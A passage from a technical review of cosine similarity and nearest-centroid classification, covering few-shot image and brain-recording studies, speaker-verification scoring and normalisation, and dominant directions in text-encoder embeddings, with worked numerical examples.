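Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They chose 1,000 concepts that the network had not seen in training, with 500 images of each, and applied the rule to every pair. Average accuracy was 92.0 per cent with one example per concept and 98.6 per cent with five. The same rule averaged about 66 per cent on the images' pixels and about 56 per cent on an untrained ResNet50. These accuracies are for choices between two concepts, where guessing gives 50 per cent, so they aren't comparable with SimpleShot's five-way results.

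The researchers then measured the geometry of each pair and compared the predicted error with the observed error. They agreed closely, even when the error was much higher for one concept than for the other. With one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the rule recognised 87 per cent of the gentians but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos, which is below chance. Random noise alone can't produce a below-chance result, but the bias term can, because a large negative B makes the average of h negative.

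Estimating the geometry takes far more images than the classifier uses. The theory therefore explains why a pair of concepts is easy or hard to tell apart, but it can't predict accuracy from the five examples alone.

Sorscher and colleagues used existing recordings from macaques that had viewed 50 images of each of 64 computer-generated objects. The recordings came from 88 sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, and 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later area that responds to whole objects. With five examples per object, accuracy was 69 per cent in V4 and 84 per cent in IT. On the same images, the older network AlexNet reached 80 per cent and ResNet50 reached 93. The formula again predicted the errors for individual pairs of objects. Each neural pattern was averaged over about 50 presentations of the same image, so the V4 and IT accuracies describe activity with most of the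 moment-to-moment noise removed.

A recording covers only a small sample of an area's neurons, which also lowers the SNR. If the full population has dimensionality D, recording M neurons divides the SNR by about √(1 + D/M). Sorscher and colleagues estimate D at about 12 for monkey IT and 35 for the network, so recording 200 neurons lowers the SNR by about 3 per cent in the monkey and 8 per cent in the network. The loss would be far larger if M were much smaller than D.

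With up to about eight examples per concept, centroids did about as well on the network's representations as a max-margin classifier, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. With more examples, the max-margin classifier was better because it can account for the spread around the centroids. The nearest-neighbour rule needed roughly e^(D/10) examples per concept to overtake centroids, or about 33 when D is 35.

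Later work extended the theory beyond object recognition. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies it to the layers of the language model LLaMa-3-8B. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) uses the SNR as a training objective for networks that learn abstract visual rules. This training reduced the noise–signal overlap, and the theory predicted the networks' errors on rules held out from training.

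### Human brain scans

The same accuracy can come from different combinations of distance, dimensionality and overlap. St-Yves and colleagues asked which of these properties explains the differences between regions of the human visual cortex. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, usually three times, in a powerful fMRI scanner. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons.

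They first checked the formula on the measured activity, using 12 broad categories such as food, vehicles and animals. They estimated the geometry from about 90 per cent of the images and measured the errors of five-example centroids on the rest, which is a stricter test than using the same images for both. The SNR predicted these errors very accurately.

For most of the later analysis, the researchers replaced the measured activity with the output of an encoding model, a network trained to predict each voxel's response to an image. The model's output does not vary randomly between viewings, and the model can predict responses to images that nobody saw in the scanner, which let the researchers study about a million pairs of ImageNet concepts. The predicted patterns had a much higher SNR than the measured ones, but the measured activity showed the same differences between regions.

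Across regions, the SNR rose with the distance between the centres (correlation 0.48) and fell with dimensionality (−0.25). The correlation with distance is moderate, corresponding to about a quarter of the variation in SNR. Comparing the regions with the raw pixels gives stronger evidence for the role of distance. Every region had a larger distance between centres than the pixels did, but also lower dimensionality and more overlap. Lower dimensionality and more overlap both increase errors, so of the three, only distance can explain why centroids of brain activity outperform centroids of pixels.

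AlexNet and ResNet50 differed from the brain in the first half of their layers, where the SNR was almost uncorrelated with the distance between centres (0.08) and rose with dimensionality (a correlation of 0.40). In the last layers the networks resembled the brain, with distance rising while dimensionality fell.

In the formula, higher dimensionality helps if everything else stays the same. The negative correlation with dimensionality in the brain is consistent with this, because average distance tended to fall as average dimensionality rose across these regions (correlation −0.86). Most of the improvement in SNR came between the pixels and the early visual areas. Among the higher areas, distance and dimensionality continued to vary, but their effects largely cancelled and accuracy barely changed. Regions with quite different geometry can therefore support centroid identification equally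 well.

fMRI probably underestimates dimensionality, because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. This may be why St-Yves and colleagues found no increase in dimensionality in the higher areas, whereas Sorscher and colleagues had found one between V4 and IT in monkeys. The species, the definitions of the areas and the images also differed. St-Yves and colleagues suggest that the brain may rely on distance because its responses vary from one viewing to the next, or because it learns by a different rule from the one used to train networks, but they tested neither idea.

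### Spread along the line and spread across it

Spreading a class's fixed total variance evenly over more dimensions leaves less of it along any one line. If the line between two centres is one of those dimensions, it carries a fifth of the variance when there are five dimensions and 2 per cent when there are 50. Even if the variance is uneven, the share in any single direction can't exceed 1/√D, or 14 per cent when D is 50. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, likewise note that the noise–signal overlap is small in high dimensions.

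This advantage comes from spreading out existing variance, and adding noise in new directions does not provide it. Suppose each of D dimensions has variance v, none of them lies along the line, and the two classes vary in perpendicular directions. The total variance is then vD, and for two centres a distance Δ apart the SNR is

SNR = Δ² √m / (2v √D)

so every added dimension of noise lowers it. St-Yves and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations of varying brain responses: the extra noise raised the measured dimensionality but lowered the SNR.

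Even this effect disappears when the centroids c_a and c_b are exact and have equal length. The sign of x·(c_a − c_b) then determines which centroid has the higher cosine with the query x, and the part of x perpendicular to the line between the centroids adds nothing to this product. For example, if the centroids are (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0), both of length 5, and the query is (3, 4, 0), its cosines with them are 1 and 0.96. Adding 100 to the query's third coordinate lowers the cosines to 0.050 and 0.048, but the first is still higher. Identification can therefore be perfect even when the cosine with the winning centroid is low. If the centroids differ in length, variation perpendicular to the line between them can change which cosine is higher.

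In practice the researcher has to estimate the centroids, and errors in those estimates make perpendicular noise matter. The estimated line between two centroids tilts away from the true one, so it picks up variation that the true line would miss. The error bound of Luthra and colleagues therefore has additional terms for estimated centroids, which contain the total variance and shrink as m grows.

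A less accurate centroid can also classify better. Sorscher and colleagues estimated the image centroids from word vectors of the concepts' names, which they mapped into the network's image space with a rotation, a shift and a change of scale. These estimates lay farther from the true centres than single images did, yet they gave 93.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.0 for one image. Images of the same concept varied less along the lines between these estimates, and this reduction in noise outweighed the error in position.

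Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested directly whether errors come from spread along the centroids. They scored each representation by its dot product with centroids scaled to length 1, which gives the same ranking as cosine, and left the representation out when computing its own class's centroid. With the image encoder DINOv3 and 1,000 classes, this rule correctly classified 85.5 per cent of images. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent when they randomly rotated each class's deviations from its centroid, which changed the directions in which the class varied but not the centroids, the size of each class or the distances among its members.

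The rotation needs the true labels, so nobody can use it to identify new images, but it isolates the cause of the errors. They occurred because class members varied towards the wrong centroids, not because the classes were too large or their centroids too close together. The same rotation brought accuracy to at least 99.9 per cent in the audio and language models that Avidan and colleagues list.

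The variation that harmed identification pointed towards a few similar classes. For an average DINOv3 class, 90 per cent of images had their strongest competitor among the same 14 or so of the 999 other classes. The leopard's main competitors were the snow leopard, the jaguar and the cheetah. A test with randomly chosen candidates would therefore make identification look easier than one that includes each source's closest competitors.

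Total spread predicted accuracy poorly. In the Qwen3 language models, tested on predicting words in children's stories, the average class radius grew from 1.98 times the centroid's length in the smallest model to 2.20 times in the largest. Accuracy still rose from 41 to 57 per cent, because less of the variation pointed towards the strongest competing class.

Avidan and colleagues' formula for many classes, which assumes normally distributed deviations, consistently overestimated accuracy because extreme deviations were more common than under a normal curve. To match the data, they had to multiply every class radius by a fitted factor, 1.32 for DINOv3 and 1.12 for Qwen3-32B. SNR-based error rates are therefore probably too low where errors depend on rare, extreme cases.

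A linear probe can correct for variation towards rival centroids, as can whitening, a transformation that evens out the variance before the comparison.

### When one class has more examples than another

The formula assumes that every class has the same number of examples. Real datasets seldom do, and unequal numbers can bias the rule toward the larger classes even if all classes are equally scattered.

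Suppose each representation is a signal of length 1, shared by its whole class, plus noise with a total variance of 4 spread over many dimensions. Two classes have signals with a cosine of 0.8. The researcher averages 4 examples to get the centroid of class a and 100 to get that of class b. Averaging n examples divides the variance of the noise by n, so the centroids have lengths of about

|c_a| = √(1 + 4/4) = 1.41 and |c_b| = √(1 + 4/100) = 1.02

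A query from class a has a length of about √(1 + 4) = 2.24. Its noise is unrelated to the noise in either centroid, so on average only the signals contribute to the dot products, which are 1 with its own centroid and 0.8 with the rival. The cosines are then

own class: 1 / (2.24 × 1.41) = 0.32

rival: 0.8 / (2.24 × 1.02) = 0.35

and the rule assigns the query to the wrong class on average. If the noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, individual queries stay so close to these averages that the rule misassigns more than 99 per cent of the queries from class a. Queries from class b score 0.44 on their own centroid and 0.25 on the other, so the rule gets nearly all of them right. A test set with 4 queries from class a for every 100 from class b would show about 96 per cent accuracy, although the rule almost never recognises class a.

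The representations themselves are easy to separate. If the researcher uses only 4 examples of each class, class b's score for a query from class a falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and class a scores higher. With 100 examples of class b, class a needs at least 7 examples to score higher on average.

*Prototype Rectification for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) derives a lower bound on the expected cosine between a centroid and the members of its class, which rises with the number of examples averaged. *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (2026) describes the consequence for image recognition systems that learn base classes from many images and later add new classes from a few. The centroids of the new classes are less similar to their own members, and images from these classes can be assigned to base classes instead.

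The remedy proposed there is to adjust the length of each centroid. Having few examples multiplies a class's expected similarity by a factor κ, which is about 0.71 for class a in the example and 0.98 for class b. Dividing each score by its κ gives 0.45 for the correct class and 0.36 for the rival, so the rule now picks the correct class. This also magnifies the noise in a small class's scores, so the method allows a partial correction, which divides by κ raised to a power between 0 and 1.

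Euclidean distance has the same problem more severely. The expected squared distance from the query to its own centroid is 4 + 4/4 = 5. The expected squared distance to the rival centroid is 0.4 + 4 + 4/100 = 4.44, where 0.4 is the squared distance between the two signals. Class a would need 10 examples for its centroid to be closer on average, compared with 7 under the cosine rule. This agrees with *Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners* (2022), which reports that cosine predictions were more consistent than Euclidean ones in networks trained with either 4 or 32 examples per class.

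Hall and Pham (2010), in *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data*, give the general condition for the Euclidean rule. Let V_a and V_b be the total variances of the classes and n_a and n_b their numbers of examples. When there are far more dimensions than examples, the rule works only if the squared distance between the class means exceeds

|V_a/n_a − V_b/n_b|

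In the example, the squared distance is 0.4 and this difference is 0.96, so the rule fails. Using equal numbers of examples removes the difference only if the classes are also equally scattered. Hall and Pham's correction accounts for unequal numbers and unequal scatter by subtracting an estimate of V/n from the squared distance to each centroid. The corrected distances here are 4.0 and 4.4, which restores the right order. *Support vector machine and its bias correction in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings* (2017) describes an equivalent rule by Aoshima and Yata. Both rules need at least two examples of each class, because a single example gives no information about spread.

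Switching to nearest neighbours doesn't solve the problem when the classes differ in spread. Hall and Pham show that the nearest-neighbour rule then works only when the squared distance between the means is greater than |V_a − V_b|. This condition doesn't depend on the number of examples in either class, so collecting more doesn't help in this high-dimensional setting, whereas for centroids it steadily reduces the effect of unequal spread.

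## Speaker recognition: training for cosine comparison

Since about 2010, speaker recognition systems have identified voices by their cosine similarity to a stored vector. Engineers now train networks so that cosine similarity separates speakers, including those who were not in the training data.

### Enrolment, thresholds and the equal error rate

To enrol a speaker, a system converts one or more of the person's recordings into vectors and stores their average as the speaker's centroid, also called a voiceprint. It then scores each new recording by the cosine similarity between its vector and the centroid. Renals (2019), in *Speaker verification*, distinguishes verification, which is deciding whether a recording comes from one specific person, from identification, which is deciding which of the enrolled speakers it comes from. In verification, the system answers yes if the score exceeds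 a threshold.

Raising the threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of these two error rates at the threshold where they are equal. If a threshold of 0.35 rejects 2 per cent of genuine recordings and accepts 2 per cent of impostor recordings, the EER is 2 per cent.

Researchers find this threshold afterwards, using the test labels, so a low EER doesn't show that a threshold chosen in advance will work. If every score in a new language were 0.1 higher, the EER within that language would stay the same, but a system using the old threshold would accept more impostors. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, therefore requires systems in its speaker recognition evaluation to output a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a recording supports "same speaker" over "different speakers", or the reverse.

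Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2011), in *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification*, compared recordings by the cosine between their i-vectors. An i-vector comes from a statistical model, not a neural network. The model describes the sound of a recording by a very long vector M and writes it as

M = m + Tw

where m describes average speech, T is a fixed matrix and w is the i-vector, with 400 entries. T captures the main ways in which recordings differ, whether the cause is the voice or the telephone line.

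Dehak and colleagues used cosine because they believed the session and the channel (the microphone and transmission line) affect an i-vector's length. When they plotted recordings of five speakers in two dimensions, each speaker's points stretched outwards from the origin, and scaling them to length 1 removed that stretch. On telephone calls by English-speaking women, cosine scoring had an EER of 2.90 per cent, compared with 3.68 per cent for a support vector machine (a trained linear classifier) on the same i-vectors and 3.17 per cent for the previous standard method, which modelled speaker and channel separately. With only ten seconds of speech for enrolment and ten for testing, cosine scoring had an EER of 12.19 per cent, compared with 16.01 per cent for the previous method.

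### Whitening by within-speaker covariance

These results also relied on a correction for directions in which one person's recordings vary a lot. For each recording, take its deviation d from the speaker's mean. The within-class covariance matrix W is the average of d dᵀ over all recordings and speakers. Within-class covariance normalisation (WCCN) replaces each vector x by

z = W^(−1/2) x

which gives one speaker's recordings a variance of 1 in every direction. This is a form of whitening, and it shrinks the directions that change most from one recording to the next.

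Suppose the centroids of speakers A and B are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the recordings of one person have a standard deviation of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. A recording of speaker A on a different phone gives the vector (6, 1). Its cosines are 0.81 with A and 0.88 with B, so the cosine rule picks B. Whitening divides the first coordinate of every vector by 4, which changes the cosines to 0.74 and 0.06, and the rule correctly picks A.

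With Euclidean distance, nearest-centroid classification after whitening is the same as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard statistical classifier. The squared distance between the whitened query and whitened centroid k is

(x − c_k)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − c_k)

LDA assumes that each class k follows a normal distribution with its own mean c_k and a shared covariance W. The class's log density at x is then minus half this squared distance, plus a constant. LDA adds the log of the class's frequency and picks the class with the largest total. If all classes are equally frequent, LDA makes the same choice as the distance rule. If the assumptions hold and the means and W are known, no rule has a lower error rate than LDA.

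The cosine version instead picks the largest

c_kᵀW⁻¹x / √(c_kᵀW⁻¹c_k)

LDA and the cosine rule agree when all centroids have the same length after whitening, just as the plain Euclidean and cosine rules agree when centroids are equally long. They can differ for a speaker with an average voice, whose centroid lies close to the origin once the data are centred. LDA assigns queries near the origin to this speaker, while the cosine rule assigns them to the centroid closest in direction.

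Speaker recognition researchers also use the name LDA for a related projection, which keeps only the directions where speakers differ most relative to the variation within each speaker. Dehak and colleagues got their best results by applying this projection and then WCCN.

Whitening can only correct for variation present in the data used to estimate W. Dehak and colleagues estimated it from collections in which the same people spoke over both landlines and mobile phones. With the support vector machine, WCCN alone beat the older method on NIST's 2006 test but not on the 2008 test. They suggest that W, estimated from 2004 and 2005 recordings, didn't suit the newer ones.

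### Losses that train for cosine

Neural networks allow engineers to reduce within-speaker variation during training. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification*, made the nearest-centroid rule itself the training objective. Each training step uses ten recordings from each of 64 speakers. The network computes a vector e for every recording, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) compares e with all 64 centroids through the scores

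S_k = w cos(e, c_k) + b

where training also sets the numbers w > 0 and b. If the true speaker is j, the loss is

−S_j + log Σ_k exp(S_k)

It falls as the recording's cosine with its own centroid rises and as its cosines with the others fall.

When comparing a recording with its own speaker's centroid, Wan and colleagues left that recording out of the centroid, which made training more stable and helped avoid trivial solutions. On 1,000 new speakers, the method had an equal error rate of 3.55 per cent, compared with 4.06 per cent for a network trained as an ordinary speaker classifier.

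The more common approach today is an angular-margin loss, which compares each recording with a learned vector w_j for every training speaker instead of a centroid. An ordinary classifier scores speaker j by

w_j·x + b_j = |w_j| |x| cos θ_j + b_j

where θ_j is the angle between x and w_j. Once a recording is on the right side of the boundary, the network can reduce the loss simply by making x longer, and recordings of the same person can remain far apart in angle.

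The additive angular margin loss removes this option by scaling both vectors to length 1. For a recording by speaker y it is

L = −log { e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / [e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s cos θ_j)] }

where s is a fixed scale and m is the margin. The loss depends on x only through its angles with the speaker vectors, so training has to express a speaker's identity through direction, which is all that cosine measures. Training also pulls each w_j towards the recordings of speaker j, so w_j acts like a centroid. For a new speaker, the average of the enrolment recordings takes its place.

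The margin makes each speaker's recordings cluster more tightly. Suppose a recording is at 60° to its own speaker's vector and at 65° to its only rival's. With s = 32 and no margin, the fraction inside the logarithm is already 0.92, so training does little to move the recording closer to its own speaker's vector. A margin of 0.2 radians, or 11.5°, makes the loss treat the first angle as 71.5°. The fraction drops to 0.03, and training still pushes the recording strongly towards that vector. *A Comparison of Metric Learning Loss Functions for End-To-End Speaker Verification* (Coria, Bredin and colleagues, 2020) compared five losses and found that this loss performed best.

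### Cosine and probabilistic scoring

The main alternative to cosine is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). It assumes that speakers' true means follow a normal distribution and that each speaker's recordings vary around the mean with covariance W. The score for two recordings x and y is

log [p(x, y | same speaker) / (p(x) p(y))]

PLDA takes account of how much each direction varies between and within speakers, but estimating these amounts requires labelled recordings from many people.

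Wang, Lee and Liu found in *Scoring of Large-Margin Embeddings for Speaker Verification* (2022) that whether cosine or PLDA works better depends on the training loss. They tested seven networks on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from online videos, and on one other dataset. Cosine had a lower EER than PLDA for all five networks trained with a margin, and a higher EER for the two trained without one. On the standard VoxCeleb test, one margin-trained network had an EER of 1.28 per cent with cosine and 1.91 per cent with PLDA, while an older network trained without a margin had 6.86 per cent with cosine and 3.23 per cent with PLDA. Most dimensions of the older network's vectors varied more within speakers than between them. In the margin-trained vectors, every dimension varied more between speakers, so PLDA had less to correct.

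When Wang, Lee and Liu kept only the diagonal of W, ignoring correlations between coordinates, PLDA's EER on the margin-trained networks was on average 10.9 per cent lower than cosine's. Ordinary PLDA therefore did worse than cosine because of how it modelled variation within speakers, and cosine was not the best possible score even for these vectors.

Margin training reduces only the kinds of variation found in the training data. NIST's 2024 evaluation compares telephone calls with the sound from videos, in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) used cosine throughout. A network with an EER of 0.76 per cent on VoxCeleb had an EER of 8.06 per cent on the NIST test, even after further training on telephone speech. Networks trained on simulated telephone audio did slightly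 better on the NIST test but worse on VoxCeleb, and adding the original audio to the training data recovered part of that loss.

Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, compared scoring methods on the same evaluation. The pairwise classifier in the table is a support vector machine trained to tell whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The figures are EERs in per cent. All four networks were trained with a margin.

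| Network | Cosine | PLDA | Pairwise classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, trained on 111,000 speakers | 6.50 | 7.26 | 4.97 |
| ResNet-221 | 9.24 | 8.15 | 7.20 |
| ReDimNet-B3 | 9.42 | 9.25 | 7.04 |
| XLS-R | 11.95 | 9.11 | 7.53 |

PLDA beat cosine on three of the four networks, so margin training does not guarantee that cosine will outperform PLDA under new conditions. The pairwise classifier was best on all four. Cosine also needed preparation. On another network, the LDA projection lowered the EER of raw cosine from 16.24 to 9.64 per cent.

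Learned scoring can also do worse than cosine. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) tested a margin-trained network on 2,200 new speakers of 38 languages that were not in its training set. Cosine with normalised scores had an error of 8.92 per cent, compared with 14.44 per cent for PLDA. The differences between one person's average vectors in two languages show which directions reflect language. Removing 30 of these directions from the 256-dimensional vectors before taking the cosine lowered the error to 8.40 per cent.

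On the development data, the same step had lowered the EER much more, from 2.70 to 2.18 per cent. Hosseini-Kivanani had estimated the language directions from those same speakers, so the smaller gain on new speakers is a better guide to how well the step works. Verification was hardest when the same-speaker pairs were in different languages and the different-speaker pairs were in the same language. This fits *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025), which found that two different speakers have higher cosines on average when they speak the same language.

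### Hubs and score normalisation

Some centroids score highly with recordings from many different people. Machine-learning researchers call such points hubs. *The relation of hubs to the Doddington zoo in speaker verification* (Schnitzer, Flexer and Schluter, 2013) connects them to the speakers who are persistently hard to verify, whom the field labels with animal names.

Part of the cause is a direction that the queries share. Scale every query to length 1 and let q be the average of the results. A centroid's average cosine over all the queries is then exactly

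c·q / |c|

so a centroid that points more towards q scores higher on average. When the true speaker's lead is small, this advantage can decide the result. Subtracting q from the scaled queries makes the average dot product zero for every centroid, but some centroids' scores still vary more than others', and these win more often by chance.

Z-norm corrects both the average and the spread of each centroid's scores. It compares the centroid with a cohort, a set of recordings by other people, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the resulting scores. A new score s for that centroid becomes (s − μ)/σ.

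For example, suppose centroid A has cosines of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 with four cohort recordings, and centroid B has cosines of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 with the same recordings. The means are 0.4 and 0.2, and both standard deviations are about 0.07. A recording of speaker B has a cosine of 0.50 with A and 0.45 with B, so the raw scores favour A. After Z-norm, A scores (0.50 − 0.40)/0.07 = 1.4 and B scores (0.45 − 0.20)/0.07 = 3.5. The normalised scores correctly favour B because the recording's cosine with B is much further above B's usual cosine with other speakers.

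T-norm does the same from the query's side, using the mean and standard deviation of the query's scores with the cohort. These are the same for every candidate, so T-norm can't change which candidate ranks first and doesn't correct hubs. It makes scores from different queries comparable, so they can share one threshold. Adaptive S-norm (AS-norm) averages the two corrections and uses only the cohort members most similar to each side. According to *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), deployed systems apply AS-norm or PLDA before the threshold rather than thresholding the raw cosine.

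The benefit of AS-norm depends on the cohort. In *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification*, Li and Lee (2026) built the cohort from the centroids of training speakers from the same kind of recordings as the test. On a hard VoxCeleb test, AS-norm lowered the EER from 1.98 to 1.81 per cent for one network and from 1.66 to 1.62 per cent for another. On the NIST evaluation, Cumani and colleagues found that AS-norm raised cosine's EER from 9.20 to 9.92 per cent, even when they chose the cohort size to suit the test data. They had too few speakers recorded under matching conditions.

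*Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising with a poor cohort can be much worse than not normalising at all. The task was to label segments of Korean meetings with the names of 53 enrolled speakers while accepting at most 1 per cent of segments by anyone else. Without normalisation, the system accepted and correctly named 81.6 per cent of the enrolled speakers' segments. Z-norm with an external cohort raised this to 85.3 per cent, but using the other enrolled speakers as the cohort lowered it to 41.7 per cent.

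Many of the speakers had enrolled in the same meetings, and the shared microphone and room made their enrolment recordings similar. Z-norm therefore subtracted a large mean from their scores. The shared recording conditions had not raised the scores of their segments from other meetings, so the system rejected most of those segments. On synthetic meetings made from audiobooks with nearly uniform sound, the enrolled cohort did about as well as the external one, which supports this explanation.

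### When the speaker may not be enrolled

In closed-set identification, the speaker is always one of the candidates, so the system only has to name the best match. Open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these". Every recording has a best match, even when the speaker isn't a candidate, so the system needs more than the best match to give that answer. The Korean meetings contained 5,061 segments spoken by people who had not enrolled, and a system that always named the best match would have misidentified all of them.

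Converting the scores into probabilities over the candidates doesn't help. Suppose the best of 30 candidates has a cosine of 0.30 and the other 29 have 0.05. With the scale of 32 used in margin training, the best candidate's share is

e^(32 × 0.30) / [e^(32 × 0.30) + 29 e^(32 × 0.05)] = 0.99

The 30 probabilities must add up to 1, so they don't allow for an unknown speaker. A probability of 0.99 means only that this candidate fits much better than the other 29. A cosine of 0.30 is convincing only if speakers outside the 30 rarely score that high.

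An open-set system therefore applies a threshold to the best score, and the threshold has to account for the number of candidates. If a stranger has probability p of passing the threshold for any one candidate, and these events are independent, the probability of passing for at least one of N candidates is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one false match is about 5 per cent with 53 candidates and 63 per cent with 1,000. To keep that chance at 1 per cent with 1,000 candidates, p would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A threshold that works well for verification can therefore produce too many false matches when the system searches a long list.

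Face recognition has the same problem. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites measurements in which enlarging the set of enrolled faces raised the scores of wrong matches but hardly changed those of true ones. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes false arrests in which the police search returned a best match although the person in the image was not in the database.

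Researchers evaluate open-set systems by both their rate of correct identifications and their rate of false alarms. In the tests by Heo and colleagues, a segment from an enrolled speaker counts as correct only if the system accepts it and names the right speaker. A segment from anyone else counts as a false alarm if the system accepts it under any name.

The other candidates' scores also help show whether the best match is genuine. A stranger who matches one enrolled speaker because of a shared microphone tends to score highly with several others too, while an enrolled speaker usually matches only one. Heo and colleagues therefore subtract half the range of the other candidates' scores from the best score. If the best score is 0.6, the result is 0.40 when the others range from 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.55 when they range from 0.05 to 0.15.

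They also lower the score when the segment's pattern of similarity to the other speakers differs from that of the candidate's enrolment recordings. This comparison ignores any constant shift or change of scale, so it avoids the error that Z-norm introduced with the same recordings. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the two corrections raised correct identification from 81.6 to 85.3 per cent on the Korean meetings and from 87.9 to 91.1 per cent on the synthetic ones. Comparing patterns produced most of the gain on the synthetic meetings.

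## Text encoders: variance held by a few directions

A text encoder turns a sentence or longer text into one vector. Search engines compare these vectors, usually by cosine similarity, to find texts with similar meanings. Engineers train many text encoders for this purpose with a contrastive loss, in which related texts take the place of images from the same class. Researchers also take sentence vectors from ordinary language models, which have learned only to predict words, by averaging all the token vectors or using the last one. In many of these models, a few directions hold much of the variance and can largely determine every cosine similarity.

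### Early findings on word vectors

Mu and Viswanath found that word vectors share a mean and a few strong directions. A word's position along the top two directions depended strongly on how common the word was. Their remedy, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and removes the strongest principal directions, about one for every 100 dimensions. They tested it on two sets of word vectors against seven collections of human similarity ratings, and it improved agreement with the ratings in 13 of 14 cases.

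*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) studied networks that give a word a different vector in each sentence. In GPT-2, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and corrected for this by subtracting the random-word average from other cosines. If that average is 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words. The correction makes cosines easier to interpret, but it lowers them all by the same amount, so it can't change which centroid ranks first.

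In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the cone to a few coordinates. The cosine of u and v is the sum of u_i v_i / (|u| |v|) over all coordinates i, so they measured each coordinate's contribution by averaging its term over random pairs of words. In layer 11 of the language model XLNet, one coordinate contributed 99.6 per cent of the average cosine. In the last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

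A constant coordinate raises all cosines together, so a high average doesn't prove that the coordinate determines which words count as similar. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate and measured how much of the variance in the old cosines the new ones explained. In layer 11 of the language model BERT, the figure was only 4.6 per cent, so deleting one coordinate out of 768 had almost completely changed which pairs were similar. The coordinates with the highest variance often had extreme values at full stops or at the first position in the text. Setting the top coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the model's predictions, so the cosines mostly reflected coordinates that the model barely used.

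The best remedy was standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the top coordinates had exceptionally high variance.

### A comparison of nineteen encoders

Parupudi investigated when such directions make cosine a poor choice. Using ten contrastively trained encoders and nine plain language models, the study compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures that need no training. It used seven datasets of sentence pairs. In three, the labels give the degree of similarity between the sentences. In two, they give whether the sentences are paraphrases, and in the other two, whether one sentence follows from the other. Each measure is scored by the rank correlation between its values and these labels, which is 1 if both order the pairs the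 same way.

Nine of the encoders were crowded, meaning that a single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the total variance. The other ten were well spread. On the well-spread encoders, cosine averaged 0.602, and the best alternative for each encoder and dataset added only 0.001. On the crowded encoders, cosine averaged 0.324, and the best alternative added 0.055. Choosing the best alternative after seeing the results inflates the gain, but only slightly here, since one rank-based measure added 0.053 by itself.

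That measure replaces each coordinate by its rank within the vector and then correlates the ranks. Measures that use absolute instead of squared differences also did well. Both approaches reduce the influence of a single large coordinate. Suppose a vector has one coordinate of 100 and 299 others with different values close to 1. The large coordinate contributes about 97 per cent of the squared length, on which cosine depends, but only about 25 per cent of the sum of absolute values. After conversion to ranks, it contributes about 1 per cent of the squared deviations from the mean.

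Parupudi also tested whether model size, vector length or training explained the gains. Qwen2.5-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral both have seven billion parameters but gained 0.067 and 0.004 from the alternatives, so size does not determine the gain. Scaling all vectors to length 1 changed the average gain by less than 0.001. Training matters mainly through the geometry it produces. The alternatives helped E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite its contrastive training, but not multilingual BERT, a plain language model that is well spread.

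Across the 19 encoders, the gain correlated with the largest coordinate's share of the variance (linear correlation 0.95, rank correlation 0.86). GPT-2 is an extreme case, but the linear correlation was still 0.91 without it. Cosine also tended to do badly on encoders whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, so it is hard to separate the effect of that concentration from the effect of a low cosine score. The correlation was still 0.93 after adjusting for cosine's score, but only one encoder combined well-spread variance with a poor cosine score.

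### Diagnostics for a shared offset and for uneven variance

Two common diagnostics measure how strongly representations share a mean direction. The mean random-pair cosine is the average cosine between randomly chosen representations, and the mean-to-norm ratio is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Two others measure how concentrated the variance is in a few dimensions. The largest single-dimension share is the fraction of the total variance in the most variable coordinate, and the participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the variance effectively occupies.

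Two artificial datasets show the difference. In both, 99 coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The 100th coordinate always equals 10 in the first dataset, and is +10 or −10 with equal probability in the second.

| Diagnostic | Always 10 | +10 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
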